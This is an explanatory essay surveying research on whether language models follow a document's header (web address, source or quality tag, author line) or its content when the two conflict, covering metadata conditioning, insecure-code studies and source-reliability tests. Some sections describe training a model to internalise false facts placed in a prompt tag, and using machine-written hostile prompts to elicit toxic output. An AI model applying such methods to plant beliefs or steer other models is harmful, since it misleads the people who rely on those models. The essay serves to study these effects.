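# Which signal a language model follows when a document's header contradicts its content

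## What a header conflict is and how to tell which signal won

A header conflict occurs when the line above a document names a source, author, date or quality level that does not fit the text below. Developers sometimes put each page's web address above its text in a language model's training data, and search tools include the address when they paste a page into a model's prompt. A forged byline or a page filed under the wrong site can cause a conflict.

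### Why text gives away its origin

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives every possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as this conditional distribution. A model trained only to predict the next token is a base model. If it is given half a recipe, it writes the other half. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to answer requests, so a user can also ask it whether the recipe is any good.

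Predicting the next word well requires guessing what kind of document it belongs to. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar. A predictor that uses only the last few words misses the bar setting and might continue with a three-course menu. The paper therefore models each document by first drawing a hidden context and then drawing words that fit it. In a header conflict, the relevant hidden context is the latent source, the kind of origin a model implicitly attributes to a text.

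A model can infer a document's origin without a label. Andreas showed this with an imaginary encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with one author per article, and trained a small neural network on them without author labels. At the fifth token of a new article, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. The inferred author type also affected what the network wrote next. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first group, it produced that group's statements 89% of the time.

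Something similar happens with real text, although real authors don't fall into such neat groups. Andreas also describes an earlier experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and forcing that unit up or down changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Neither experiment involved a header. They show only that text alone carries usable evidence about its author, which a header can contradict.

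### Headers learned in training and labels placed in a prompt

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) puts a header such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" above a document, separated by a blank line. The header includes only the site's name, not the rest of the page's address. The paper's motivating example is Apple's Tim Cook. Web pages about him range from jokes ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") to biographies, and the header gives the model a clue about which kind follows.

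Researchers call training on documents that begin with such lines metadata conditioning. The header can contain information other than a URL, such as the fine-grained quality score tested in *Beyond URLs* (2025). The practice also extends beyond small research models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model of 196 billion parameters whose pretraining examples each began with a readable line giving content type, language, domain and source.

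A source label in a prompt can look identical to a metadata header from training, even when the model never trained on such headers. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave instruction-tuned models a set of web documents, each under a line reading "Context document i source:" and an address. They argue that language models learn from undifferentiated text without metadata, and so have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial cues of style. Step 3.5 Flash shows that this is no longer true of every model. Where it is true, training has built no special link between a line in that position and the text below it, but the model can still use the label as it would any other statement in the prompt.

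Gao and colleagues invented a suitable web address for each of ten standard benchmarks (www.factquizmaster.com for one set of science questions, for instance) and placed it above the questions. They tested an ordinary model and a model trained on headers with the same addresses. The ordinary model's average score barely moved, from 55.7 to 55.8, while the header-trained model's score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. This gain is small, and each model came from a single training run, though the researchers argue that the variance between runs is low.

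In a second test in the same paper, Gao and colleagues had both models write freely after a Wikipedia address, and a classifier found the results less toxic than text written without it. Toxicity fell more in the header-trained model, but it also fell in the ordinary one. Ordinary web text contains many addresses and bylines, so a model can presumably learn a little about what follows them without special training. Neither test contained a conflict, because the benchmark questions were neutral text and the toxicity test had no text under the header.

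Training can also turn one kind of label into the other. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed a false fact in a tag at the top of the prompt. The original model answered as if the fact were its own knowledge in 9% of responses to simple questions. They then trained the model on documents about ten thousand other false facts, with each document's fact in the tag above it, and the share rose to 86% for facts the model had never seen. The change came from training on text under the tag. The tag is similar to the headers discussed here, but it contained a claim and named no source, and the training documents agreed with it.

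### An encyclopedia address above an angry post

Suppose a document opens with "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and continues like this:

> are you people actually serious?? the eiffel tower opened in 1899, NOT whenever your stupid guidebook says. my grandad was there. learn to read before you post

A header conflict occurs when, for example, a document's header gives an encyclopedia's address but everything below it looks like a forum. The content is unlikely given the header, but not impossible. Wikipedia has talk pages where editors argue, sometimes rudely, and a header that gives only the site's name does not distinguish those pages from articles.

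The post conflicts with its header in style, quality and factual accuracy, and editing the post can separate the three. If we correct the date and add a reference but keep the shouting, the remaining conflict is mostly one of style, because the information is good but the register is wrong for the source. If we instead rewrite the post in level encyclopedia prose that is repetitive, vague and unsourced, the conflict is one of quality. A quality score in the header can create a conflict of quality without one of style, since a high score above a bad text implies nothing about register. If we take a polished, well-organised entry on the tower and change one digit so that it gives the opening year as 1899, the style and quality fit the address and only the factual claim conflicts with it.

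The conflict of claims differs from the others because its header contains no date. The header bears on the date only through the expectation that an encyclopedia would get it right. Training is a third possible source of the answer, since almost any model will have read the correct year many times there. A model that answers 1889 may therefore have used neither the header nor the post. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for any disagreement between two texts in a prompt, or between a text and what the model learned in training.

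Experiments can rule out the model's memory as a third influence by using invented subject matter. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) asked 13 instruction-tuned models about fictional people, buildings and organisations. They also presented the competing facts as bare tables, which took style out of the comparison. This design cleanly isolates the label's effect on a claim, but it can't test a conflict between label and style, because a bare table has no style that could contradict a newspaper or government label.

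### Four measures of winning

"The model followed the header" can mean at least four things, and they call for different experiments. With the Eiffel Tower post they look like this:

| Measure | What the experimenter does | The header wins if | The content wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Lets the model write on after the post | The text settles into encyclopedia prose | The ranting goes on |
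| Answer | Asks when the tower opened | The address makes 1899 a more likely answer | The model discounts the date as it would under a forum address |
| Rating | Asks how good or reliable the text is | The rating rises because of the address | The rating stays the same under any address |
| Internalised claim | Trains the model on the document, removes it and asks later | The address makes the model more likely to have learned 1899 | The model learns the date no better than from an unlabelled rant |

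The natural way to test a base model is to look at how it continues the document, since continuing text is all it does. The experimenter needs a way to score the continuation, such as the toxicity classifier in the Wikipedia test, and also needs to run the same post without the header. Otherwise a calm continuation is little evidence that the model followed the header, because the continuation might have been calm without it.

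Schuster and colleagues compute a source preference from a model's answers. They show the model two conflicting facts without source labels and record the probability it gives to one of them. Then they add the labels and record how much that probability changes, which is the source preference. If the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65 when the label above that fact names a government office and the label above the other names a social media user, the source preference is 0.15. They subtract the unlabelled result because a model may favour one fact for reasons unrelated to its source. They also run every pair in both orders because models tend to favour an option for its position alone.

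The same principle applies when a model rates a single text. The experimenter changes only the author or source label and asks for a new rating each time. The change in the rating is the attribution bias. If the rating stays the same, the model followed the content.

Internalisation is the hardest to establish, because a model can repeat a claim without having taken it in. Sutradhar and Roger count a fact as internalised only if the model acts on it and never mentions the prompt as its source, either in its answer or in the reasoning before it. The untrained model fails mostly on the second condition, because its answers nearly always credit the prompt when they accept a tagged fact. They also used a tool that translates a model's intermediate states into words. When the untrained model processed an answer based on a false tagged fact, the tool produced words such as "false" and "wrong" far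 more often than when the prompt contained no fact.

A model may assert a claim without qualification while still storing the opposite internally. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models trained to assert false facts all did so when questioned afterwards, but differed in how strongly the true fact still outweighed the false one internally. An experimenter who trains a model on the Eiffel Tower post and gets the answer "1899" therefore can't be sure that the model has stored that date as true.

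### Why the measures can disagree

Part of the reason is that the four measures have different standards. A continuation should be likely, an answer should be true, and a rating should be fair to the text. The same header can even support different dates. If the model is writing the next paragraph of an encyclopedia article, the address makes 1889 more likely, because encyclopedias print that year. If a user asks when the tower opened and the model consults the document, the address makes 1899 more credible. An experimenter who does not specify the measure could count either year as evidence that the model followed the header.

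Models also do not reliably act on their own judgements. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the source whose facts each model had favoured in practice. They did this for 15 contrasts between sources, giving 195 comparisons. The stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour and was stronger in 139 of them, and pointed significantly the opposite way in 38. The models rated sources rather than texts, so these results only approximate the rating measure, but a reversal in about a fifth of cases is too common to ignore.

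Ahdritz and Kleiman found the same gap in longer pieces of writing. In one case, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a Wikipedia-style article and a piece of fan fiction and asked for a factual summary. The model wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary included, by name, a grant programme that existed only in the story. This happened even though the story's label and style both indicated that it was unreliable. A model could likewise give the angry post a low rating and then answer 1899.

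### Three views

One view is that the model follows the header because it comes first and indicates what kind of document will follow. The model would then treat an angry post under an encyclopedia header as oddly written encyclopedia text.

The opposing view is that the model follows the content. The header is only one short line, while each further token of the post adds evidence that the text comes from a forum, so on this view the address soon stops mattering.

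The remaining view is that a model weighs each signal by how well it predicted text in training. The model would then rely on the address if the pages it learned from were accurately labelled, and on the post if they were badly labelled.

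## The case that the header decides

A header should be most likely to override the text below it in a model whose training documents almost all had headers. Researchers have trained such models since at least 2019, and the headers clearly change what the models write. But nearly all of these experiments gave the model only a header, or a header and a short prompt that could have come from many sources, so they didn't test whether the header overrides text that contradicts it.

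### Control codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on text that began with a control code, a short label such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews" that identified which part of the training data the text came from. They cut the data into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and repeated the code at the start of each one, so even in a long document the code was never more than 512 tokens from the text the model was predicting.

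Such a model learns the probability of a text x given a code c, one token at a time:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

This is probably the best theoretical argument for the first view. The code appears in every factor of the formula, so the model still conditions on it when predicting the hundredth token. But the earlier tokens appear there too, and the formula doesn't give the code more weight than them. The model has to learn from its data how much weight to give the code relative to the text as the text grows.

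The code had a large effect on the output when the prompt was only a few words long. After the opening "A knife", the Horror code led to a scream and a weeping spider, while the Reviews code led to a satisfied customer and a rating of 4.0. "My neighbor is" became a complaint about a jerk under the Relationships code and a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under the Legal code.

Some of the training documents also began with their full web address, so Keskar and colleagues could invent addresses and see what the model wrote. They took a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and changed only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. An address containing "star spotted" produced an astronomy story when the site was CNN and a sighting of Winona Ryder when it was an entertainment site. A header can therefore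 change the facts in a text as well as its style, at least when nothing else in the prompt determines them.

In one example where the header and text do conflict, Keskar and colleagues put the code for a politics forum above a prompt that began in French, a pairing they had not found in the training data. The model continued in French and wrote a forum post, with a title, a body and a made-up link to the forum. It took the language from the text and the genre from the header, perhaps with some help from the prompt's political subject. A model could likewise follow both signals in the Eiffel Tower post by continuing it as an argument on a Wikipedia talk page, and a test that records only which signal won would miss that. The French prompt is a single example, though, and the researchers picked it to show off the model.

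Keskar and colleagues also used the model to rank codes by how well each one predicts a given sentence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code c given a text x is proportional to p(x | c) × p(c). They gave every code the same p(c), because the codes' true shares of the training data favoured the biggest sources too heavily. For "Global warming is a lie." the top two codes were forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the top code was a forum for simple explanations. So the model's probabilities give a measure of how badly a header fits a text, though evidently an unstable one. The ranking doesn't show whether that measure affects what the model writes under a wrong header.

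### Tags for good and bad sentences

A header can state quality instead of origin. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used an automatic classifier to score every sentence in their training data for toxicity. They put a "good" tag before each sentence that scored below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. In separate experiments, they tagged sentences by whether they contained personal information, and lines of Python code by whether they followed the language's style guide. The tags were meant to let the model learn from unpleasant text without imitating it later, because it would learn that such text follows a "bad" tag.

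They then started the model with a "good" tag and let it write. Its samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model of the same size trained without tags. This thirteenfold reduction from one symbol is probably the most impressive result in favor of the header. But the models had only 124 million parameters, and there was no text for the tag to contradict.

The sampling method also made the output more likely to follow the header tag. For toxicity and personal information, the researchers set the probability of both tags to zero during generation, according to a chapter on the same experiments in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). Every sentence in the training data had a tag before it, so a model that predicted a rude sentence next could have generated a "bad" tag first. Blocking the tags prevented the model from departing from the header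 in this way.

Korbak and colleagues came closer to testing a conflict when they gave the model hostile prompts. They had another language model write prompts designed to draw out offensive replies, used the most effective ones as examples for writing more, and repeated this for ten rounds. Such a prompt makes an offensive continuation likely, while the tag makes it unlikely. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged model's scores stayed lower than the ordinary model's by up to a factor of ten, even after the last round. But its scores rose with every round and showed no clear sign of a plateau, so the hostile text still had an effect despite the tag.

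This comparison is weak because it compares two different trained models. A cleaner test would give the same model the same hostile prompts under a "good" tag, a "bad" tag and no tag. Korbak and colleagues also trained a model on filtered data without tags, and it also resisted the prompts well, so robustness alone doesn't prove that a header caused it. However, the tagged model was trained on the toxic sentences that the filter would have removed, and the tag is the most obvious explanation for why it didn't repeat them.

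The tags also came before individual sentences, which Korbak and colleagues found worked substantially better than the more usual practice of one tag per document. One likely reason is that a sentence tag is more accurate, since a mostly polite document can contain a few insults. Another is that when a rude sentence precedes a civil one in the training data, a "good" tag stands between them, so the model learns to follow the tag over the tone of what it has just read. The model gets no such practice from web addresses at the top of pages if every address is the true one. If this second explanation is right, the results with sentence tags overstate how much an ordinary document header would influence the model in a conflict.

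Training with tags for longer also improved the results. In the experiment on personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags in only the second half, and 0.0023 with tags in only the last tenth.

### Web addresses above ordinary pages

Gao and colleagues' metadata conditioning puts the header back at the top of the document. They trained their main model, which had 1.6 billion parameters, on 160 billion tokens. For the first 90% of training, they placed the site's address above each document and scored the model only on predicting the text below the address. For the last 10%, they trained it on documents without addresses.

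They added that last stage because a model that has only seen text under headers does badly without them. When they left the stage out and tested the model on questions without headers, it averaged 50.3 over ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. On a set of commonsense questions, it scored 37.2, compared with 64.8. Each question came with five worked examples, so the model did worse without the header even though the prompt contained plenty of evidence about what kind of text it was.

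A supporter of the first view can take this as a sign that the model had come to depend on the header for information it could have worked out from the text. Another possible explanation is that a page without a header was an unfamiliar format for the model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* offers this second explanation, as a conjecture, for a similar penalty in the tagged models. Testing the model with a wrong header could help distinguish the two explanations, because the format would be familiar and only the information would be wrong, but Gao and colleagues report scores for this model only without a header.

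Web addresses still influenced their finished model, even though its last 16 billion tokens of training were text without headers. To test toxicity under a Wikipedia address, they followed the procedure of Korbak and colleagues, generating 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens and scoring them with the same classifier. They report that the address reduced toxic output several-fold compared with ordinary generation. It also reduced toxic output in a model trained without headers, though by less, so training on headers accounts for only part of the effect.

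Gao and colleagues, in their introduction, credit the invented address factquizmaster.com with a gain of six percentage points on commonsense questions, but in their detailed results they attribute that gain to www.factmonster.com, a real trivia site. They used the invented address for a different set of questions, on elementary science, where it appears to have had almost no effect. With it, the header-trained model's score rose from 51.2 to 51.6 and the ordinary model's from 46.0 to 46.2. The ordinary model's score on the same questions varied by about as much (45.8 to 46.2) when they repeated the last tenth of its training on three different sets of data.

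Without worked examples, the header-trained model got 54.7% of the commonsense questions right with no address and 60.9% with the address of a real site, factmonster.com. With five worked examples in the prompt, it got 63.8% right with no address and only slightly more, 65.2%, with another invented quiz address. The comparison is loose because the addresses differ, but it suggests that the header gave the model information that the examples would also have given it.

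### Which headers speed up training and which steer

Headers can also make training more efficient. Gao and colleagues' model, trained with headers, matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens while using a third less data. Later comparisons of header types give reasons not to treat this as further evidence that models follow headers.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For each model, 90% of the documents had one kind of header and the rest, mixed in throughout, had an empty one. They compared full web addresses, a quality score from 0 to 5, and a label giving topic and format, such as "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article". Only the address sped up training. With it, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on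 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included worked examples.

The follow-up study, *Beyond URLs*, used the same setup and found that the other headers had been too coarse. After filtering, the quality score took only three values. Replacing it with a two-digit score between 25 and 50 sped up training about as much as the address did. More detailed topic and format labels, which a language model wrote freely for each document, also helped. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks. Each question came with five worked examples, and models trained with headers were tested with an empty one.

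| Header during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 |
| "https://" and nothing more | 46.6 |
| Five meaningless tokens | 47.1 |
| Address plus three-level quality score | 46.1 |

All the differences are small. Fan and colleagues also tried to reproduce the two-stage method of Gao and colleagues on their own data and scored 46.7, no better than the model without headers. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain this.

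The two rows for headers without content are the most useful ones here. *Beyond URLs* measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, in the model trained on full addresses. Most of the attention to the header went to "https://", which is identical on every page, yet training with that prefix alone brought no improvement. A researcher who measured attention could easily conclude that the model was relying on the header, when most of that attention went to a part with no information in it.

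Adding the same five meaningless tokens to every document still produced some of the speedup in training. The model's attention to these tokens varied with the document's quality, so it apparently used them to store a judgement formed from the text. The tokens contained no information about the document, so they could not have decided that judgement. Faster training is therefore weak evidence that the header decides, even though the headers that work best do contain information.

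Combining headers brought no lasting gain. With the address and the three-level quality score together, the model finished slightly below the one trained without headers. Fan and colleagues suspect that the two gave conflicting signals, because the groups a model forms from addresses may not match those in a quality scale. With the address and the two-digit score, the model learned faster at first but finished at about the level of ordinary training. In both cases each header described the text accurately, so any conflict was between the two parts of the header. Still, the results show that a model may gain less from an informative header when another is added.

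For steering, the order was different. Topic and format labels had done nothing for training speed in the first study, but they gave the best control over what the model wrote. Fan and colleagues measured this with a technique that exaggerates the header's influence. At each step the model scores every possible next token twice, once without the header (s₀) and once with it (s₁), and the program chooses according to

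s₀ + γ(s₁ − s₀).

When γ is 0, the header has no effect, and when γ is 1, it has its usual effect. Above 1, the program pushes the text further towards the header than the model would on its own.

The researchers gave the models 50 prompts on health and 50 on history and had GPT-4o rate the continuations from 1 to 10 for accuracy, coherence and relevance. Adding a matching topic label and amplifying it with γ at 1.5 raised the rating from 8.0 to 9.1 for health and from 5.4 to 7.2 for history. At natural strength, the same label barely changed the ratings, which were 8.3 for health and 5.2 for history. The prompts already made their topic clear, so a header repeating it added little until the researchers amplified it.

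Training on headers did not always improve a model's results. On the history prompts with an amplified "Quality Score: 5" header, a model that had never seen a quality score in training outperformed the model trained on such scores, 7.0 to 6.5.

### Headers that do not fit

The main objection to the first view is that a model can follow the header when the content gives no signal of its own and still follow the content when the two conflict. Answering it would require giving a header-trained model a substantial text from one site under another site's address and measuring what the model does next. None of the experiments described here does this systematically or trains a model on addresses shuffled between documents, though some are partial substitutes.

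Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address in training with a random code, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", shared by all of that site's pages. The model's average score was 56.7, the same as with real addresses, which rules out the words in the address as the source of the training benefit. The codes did not contradict the pages, though, because each one still belonged to a single site and predicted its text well. Any meaning a code had for the model came from the pages beneath it. An invented address could hardly steer a model trained this way, since it would be one more unfamiliar string.

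They also put the address of 4chan, an image board known for offensive posts, above school science and commonsense questions. This is a mild conflict, because a tidy quiz question is unlikely to appear there. As expected, the header lowered scores on all four sets of questions, by between 0.6 and 2.9 points compared with no address. The largest drop, on the easier science questions, was from 69.6% to 66.7%. The model still answered almost as well under a header that, taken at face value, should have made a careful answer much less likely. This counts against the strong form of the view, although nobody knows how well 4chan's users would do on the same quiz.

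In the clearest mismatch, Fan and colleagues put the label "Topic: Fashion & Beauty, Format: Personal Blog" above the words "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" and varied γ, the strength of the header's influence. With no header influence, the model wrote that Caesar was trying to become king. At natural strength, it wrote that his assassins feared he would threaten their power, then began describing what Romans wore. At γ = 2 it gave the reason as "his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4 it wrote that he wore too much jewellery.

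The researchers present this to show how far steering can go, and say that the model only sometimes produces such absurdities. At natural strength, the header changed the subject of the following sentences but left the historical claim more or less intact, even though the content was only five words long. The header overrode the claim only when the researchers at least doubled its natural effect (γ ≥ 2).

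## The case that the content decides

If the content decides, a model should continue bad text with more bad text, even when a label calls the text good or a user asks for something better. Computer code is convenient for testing this because an experimenter can measure a program's quality by running it.

### Buggy examples and a request for correct code

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on public GitHub code, on 158 short programming problems. Each problem had a written description and tests for checking the solution. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early or a single mistyped character. Code like this often runs without an error message but gives the wrong answer.

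The researchers then put three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy, above each problem. For comparison, they also ran the problems with no examples. In some prompts, they added a comment just before the new problem telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and a comment asking for correct code helped only a little. The gap was wider in larger models. This fits the content view, since a better predictor of text should also be better at matching the quality of the code so far. It also counts against the hope that more capable models will simply ignore bad examples. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than it did after correct ones.

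Chen and colleagues considered another explanation, that buggy examples confuse the model because they are so unusual. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen ordinary bugs.

Unlike a header, the comment came after the examples, gave an instruction instead of a source, and acknowledged that the earlier code might be wrong. The experiment therefore tested a request for good code against examples of bad code. Codex's training data probably contained few such comments, so the model had little chance to learn what kind of code follows them. The quality tags of Korbak and colleagues worked much better, but their models were trained with a tag before every sentence. Chen and colleagues suggested training on quality labels as a remedy for code models too.

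### An author's name and an insecure function

A line at the top of a code file that names its author is a header in the full sense. Pearce and colleagues tested the effect of this line on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They gave Copilot a small Python web application with one function missing. The function had to delete an email address from a database, and a careless version would let an attacker insert commands through the address, a weakness called SQL injection. The researchers changed one thing in the file at a time, collected up to 25 valid suggestions for each version, and counted the vulnerable ones with an automatic checker. The table gives their main results.

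| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Author line naming Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 |
| Author line naming Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 |
| Comment "fixed sql injection vulnerability" above the function | 12 of 25 |
| Request to write the function "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Misspelled comments and function names | 13 of 23 |
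| Another database function added, secure | 0 of 18 |
| Another database function added, insecure | 17 of 18 |

Petrov was the lead author of urllib3, then the most popular third-party Python library, and the researchers expected his name to lead to safer code. The number of vulnerable suggestions fell only from 6 to 4. It rose to 11 with the name of Pearce, who led the study. Neither change means much, because switching from spaces to tabs, which has nothing to do with security, raised the number to 9. The existing code almost completely decided the outcome: 94% of the suggestions were vulnerable when the file contained an insecure function, and none were when it contained a secure one.

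The comment about a fixed vulnerability works like a header that states quality. The number of vulnerable suggestions doubled with this comment, although it should have made secure code more likely. Perhaps Copilot had learned that such comments tend to appear in code with a history of security problems, but with so few suggestions the increase may also be due to chance.

The experiment measured the two signals separately, so the header never contradicted the content. The author lines stood above code that was neither especially good nor bad, and the researchers added the insecure function to a file without an author line. The content had a far larger effect than the header on the same task. A fairer test would put Petrov's name at the top of the file with the insecure function. A personal name may also be an unusually weak header, since few programmers have written enough public code for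 a model to learn what follows their name.

### Newer models and coding agents

Researchers have since repeated the insecure-code test on much stronger models, and most still find an effect. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from real security flaws in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they removed the flawed code and asked a model to write a replacement from a description that did not mention security. They then ran ordinary tests and a working attack against the result. Across six models, including GPT-5.4, the share of code that worked but could be attacked rose 6.3 percentage points when they added one insecure example to the prompt, even when the prompt also contained code with the right safeguard.

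In one task, GPT-5.4 had to write the part of an image reader that reads a GIF file's width and height. An image with zero width would crash the program. When the prompt included the code for another image format, which rejected such sizes, the model copied the check and its code was safe in every run. When the prompt instead included any of four other selections of code from the same project, all without the check, the model's code passed the ordinary tests but failed against the attack every time.

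In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, programs that let a model search a project, edit its files and run its code without step-by-step instructions. In 96 tasks, an agent had to write a new web application in a folder that already held unrelated applications. Insecure applications in the folder reduced the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4% on average, compared with an empty folder.

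The effect was much larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The agent filled in missing code while similar code elsewhere in the project was either safer or less safe. The share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average in the less safe version. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.4%, because it compares insecure code with secure code rather than with no code. Still, every agent did worse with insecure code around it, and the C and C++ tests included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

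Instructions influenced the agents about as much as they influenced Codex. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code, or reminding them about security in general terms, weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Telling them to follow the existing style strengthened it.

Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to review and explain their own vulnerable code. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, which suggests that the content may determine what a model writes without determining how it rates the code afterwards. In 76.5% of cases, they said they had followed code elsewhere in the project, but this is weaker evidence because a model's account of why it wrote something may not be accurate.

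*SoK* (2025) is evidence against this view. It took 200 real functions with known flaws, covering 75 types of weakness, and gave models either the flawed or the repaired version with identical instructions. Models reproduced vulnerabilities no less often when they were given the repaired code. A repair often changes only a line or two, so the models may have barely distinguished the two versions. The insecure functions used by Pearce and colleagues, by contrast, were complete examples of the wrong method.

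The author-name test has not been followed up in the same way. The most similar recent study, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), varied the description of the user who asked for the code. In 16,117 programs from the open model GPT-OSS-120B, an automatic checker found between 34 and 71 security issues for each description and 48 when there was no description, with no systematic pattern. But a user's background gives no reason to expect insecure code, so this result is little evidence about the effect of an author line that does give such a reason.

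### Copying a flaw or inferring a careless author

These results have two possible explanations, with different implications for the view that content decides. A model might infer from insecure code that a careless programmer wrote the whole file, and then write as that programmer would. In that case the content has changed the model's estimate of the source, which is what a header is supposed to do. Or the model might just copy the nearest example of how to do the job, without inferring anything about who wrote it.

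The Codex experiment favours the view that the model writes like a careless programmer. The three buggy examples solved different problems from the one the model had to solve, so it usually couldn't have copied the bug. The newer studies point to copying instead. Sun and colleagues found only small changes in the new application's security when the flaws in the neighbouring applications were of kinds that could not occur in it. If the agents had been writing like a careless programmer, those flaws should also have made the new application less secure. Yu and colleagues similarly found almost no effect from adding security-themed code from an unrelated project.

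The models differ as well as the tests. Codex was close to a base model, while developers have trained the newer models extensively to give useful answers, which may have made them less likely to match the general quality of a file. They still follow patterns in the file. A header that names a poor source contains no such pattern, which may partly explain why the insecure function had so much more influence than the author's name.

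### Stories under a fan fiction address

The SMeL Test applies the question to factual claims. Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o imitate seven kinds of source in documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. The reliable sources were Encyclopedia Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia. The others were the forums Reddit and 4chan, the story site fanfiction.net, and rambling conspiratorial texts with the source "Unknown". In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, and a character in a story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

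In the simplest of the three tasks, the prompt contained one unreliable document and 15 irrelevant web pages. The researchers asked a question that only the unreliable document answered, such as the size of the budget. The prompt told the model to judge the quality of its sources, discard the less trustworthy ones, and write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Any other reply counted as an error. When the unreliable document was a story from fanfiction.net, nine of the ten models gave the story's figure at least 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, giving it 71.3% of the time.

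The header and content agree here, since a reader would expect a story under that address. This case shows that a model can still repeat what the text says even when the header is correct, the style supports it, and the prompt contains an explicit warning.

The result may overstate the models' gullibility. The institute existed only in the documents, so a model could reasonably take a question about the institute's budget as a question about the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman note that the models occasionally suspected that the facts were made up. A model that answers "$9.5 billion" also might not defend the figure if challenged.

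### When a reliable document is also present

In another task, the prompt contained a reliable and an unreliable document that gave slightly different figures for the same fact. The model had to answer with the figure from the reliable document, and "I don't know" now counted as an error. In the last task, the model wrote a factual summary from two documents that each contained a fact the other lacked, and including the fact from the unreliable document counted as an error. The table gives the percentage of errors on fan fiction for eight of the ten models. In the two-document tasks, the reliable document was in the style of Britannica.

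| Model | Story alone | Story contradicts Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 98.3 | 4.2 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 99.8 | 14.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.8 | 25.5 | 35.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0 | 23.0 | 62.3 |

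The first two columns differ greatly. OpenAI's o3 repeated the story's figure almost every time when the story was its only source, but erred in fewer than 3% of cases when it also had an encyclopedia entry that disagreed. The models evidently can tell a story from an encyclopedia. With both sources they only need to pick the better figure, but with the story alone they have to withhold the only figure they have.

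The middle column also counts against a strong form of the content view, in which models pay no attention to where a claim comes from. A model like that would choose between the two figures more or less at random and be wrong about half the time. Some models came close to this when the sources were less far apart. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, was wrong 45.8% of the time when a New York Times article contradicted a Reddit post. But against fan fiction all ten models did clearly better than chance, so they were using the address, the style or both. (How models rank kinds of source is a matter for "Whether a source label settles which claim is believed".)

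Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did best on contradictions. The three from OpenAI had error rates of 8% or less in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and source pair. The exception was o3, which was wrong 27.7% of the time when Wikipedia was set against a text of unknown source. Ahdritz and Kleiman think reasoning helps because the model writes down which source is more reliable and can then use that judgement in its answer. Size did not help in the same way. When a story contradicted Britannica, the larger Llama model was wrong 33.0% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the smaller one.

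The order of the documents also affected some models' accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate when the reliable document came first, and GPT-4o was usually more accurate when it came last. Both models made errors in both orders, so position accounts for only part of the errors.

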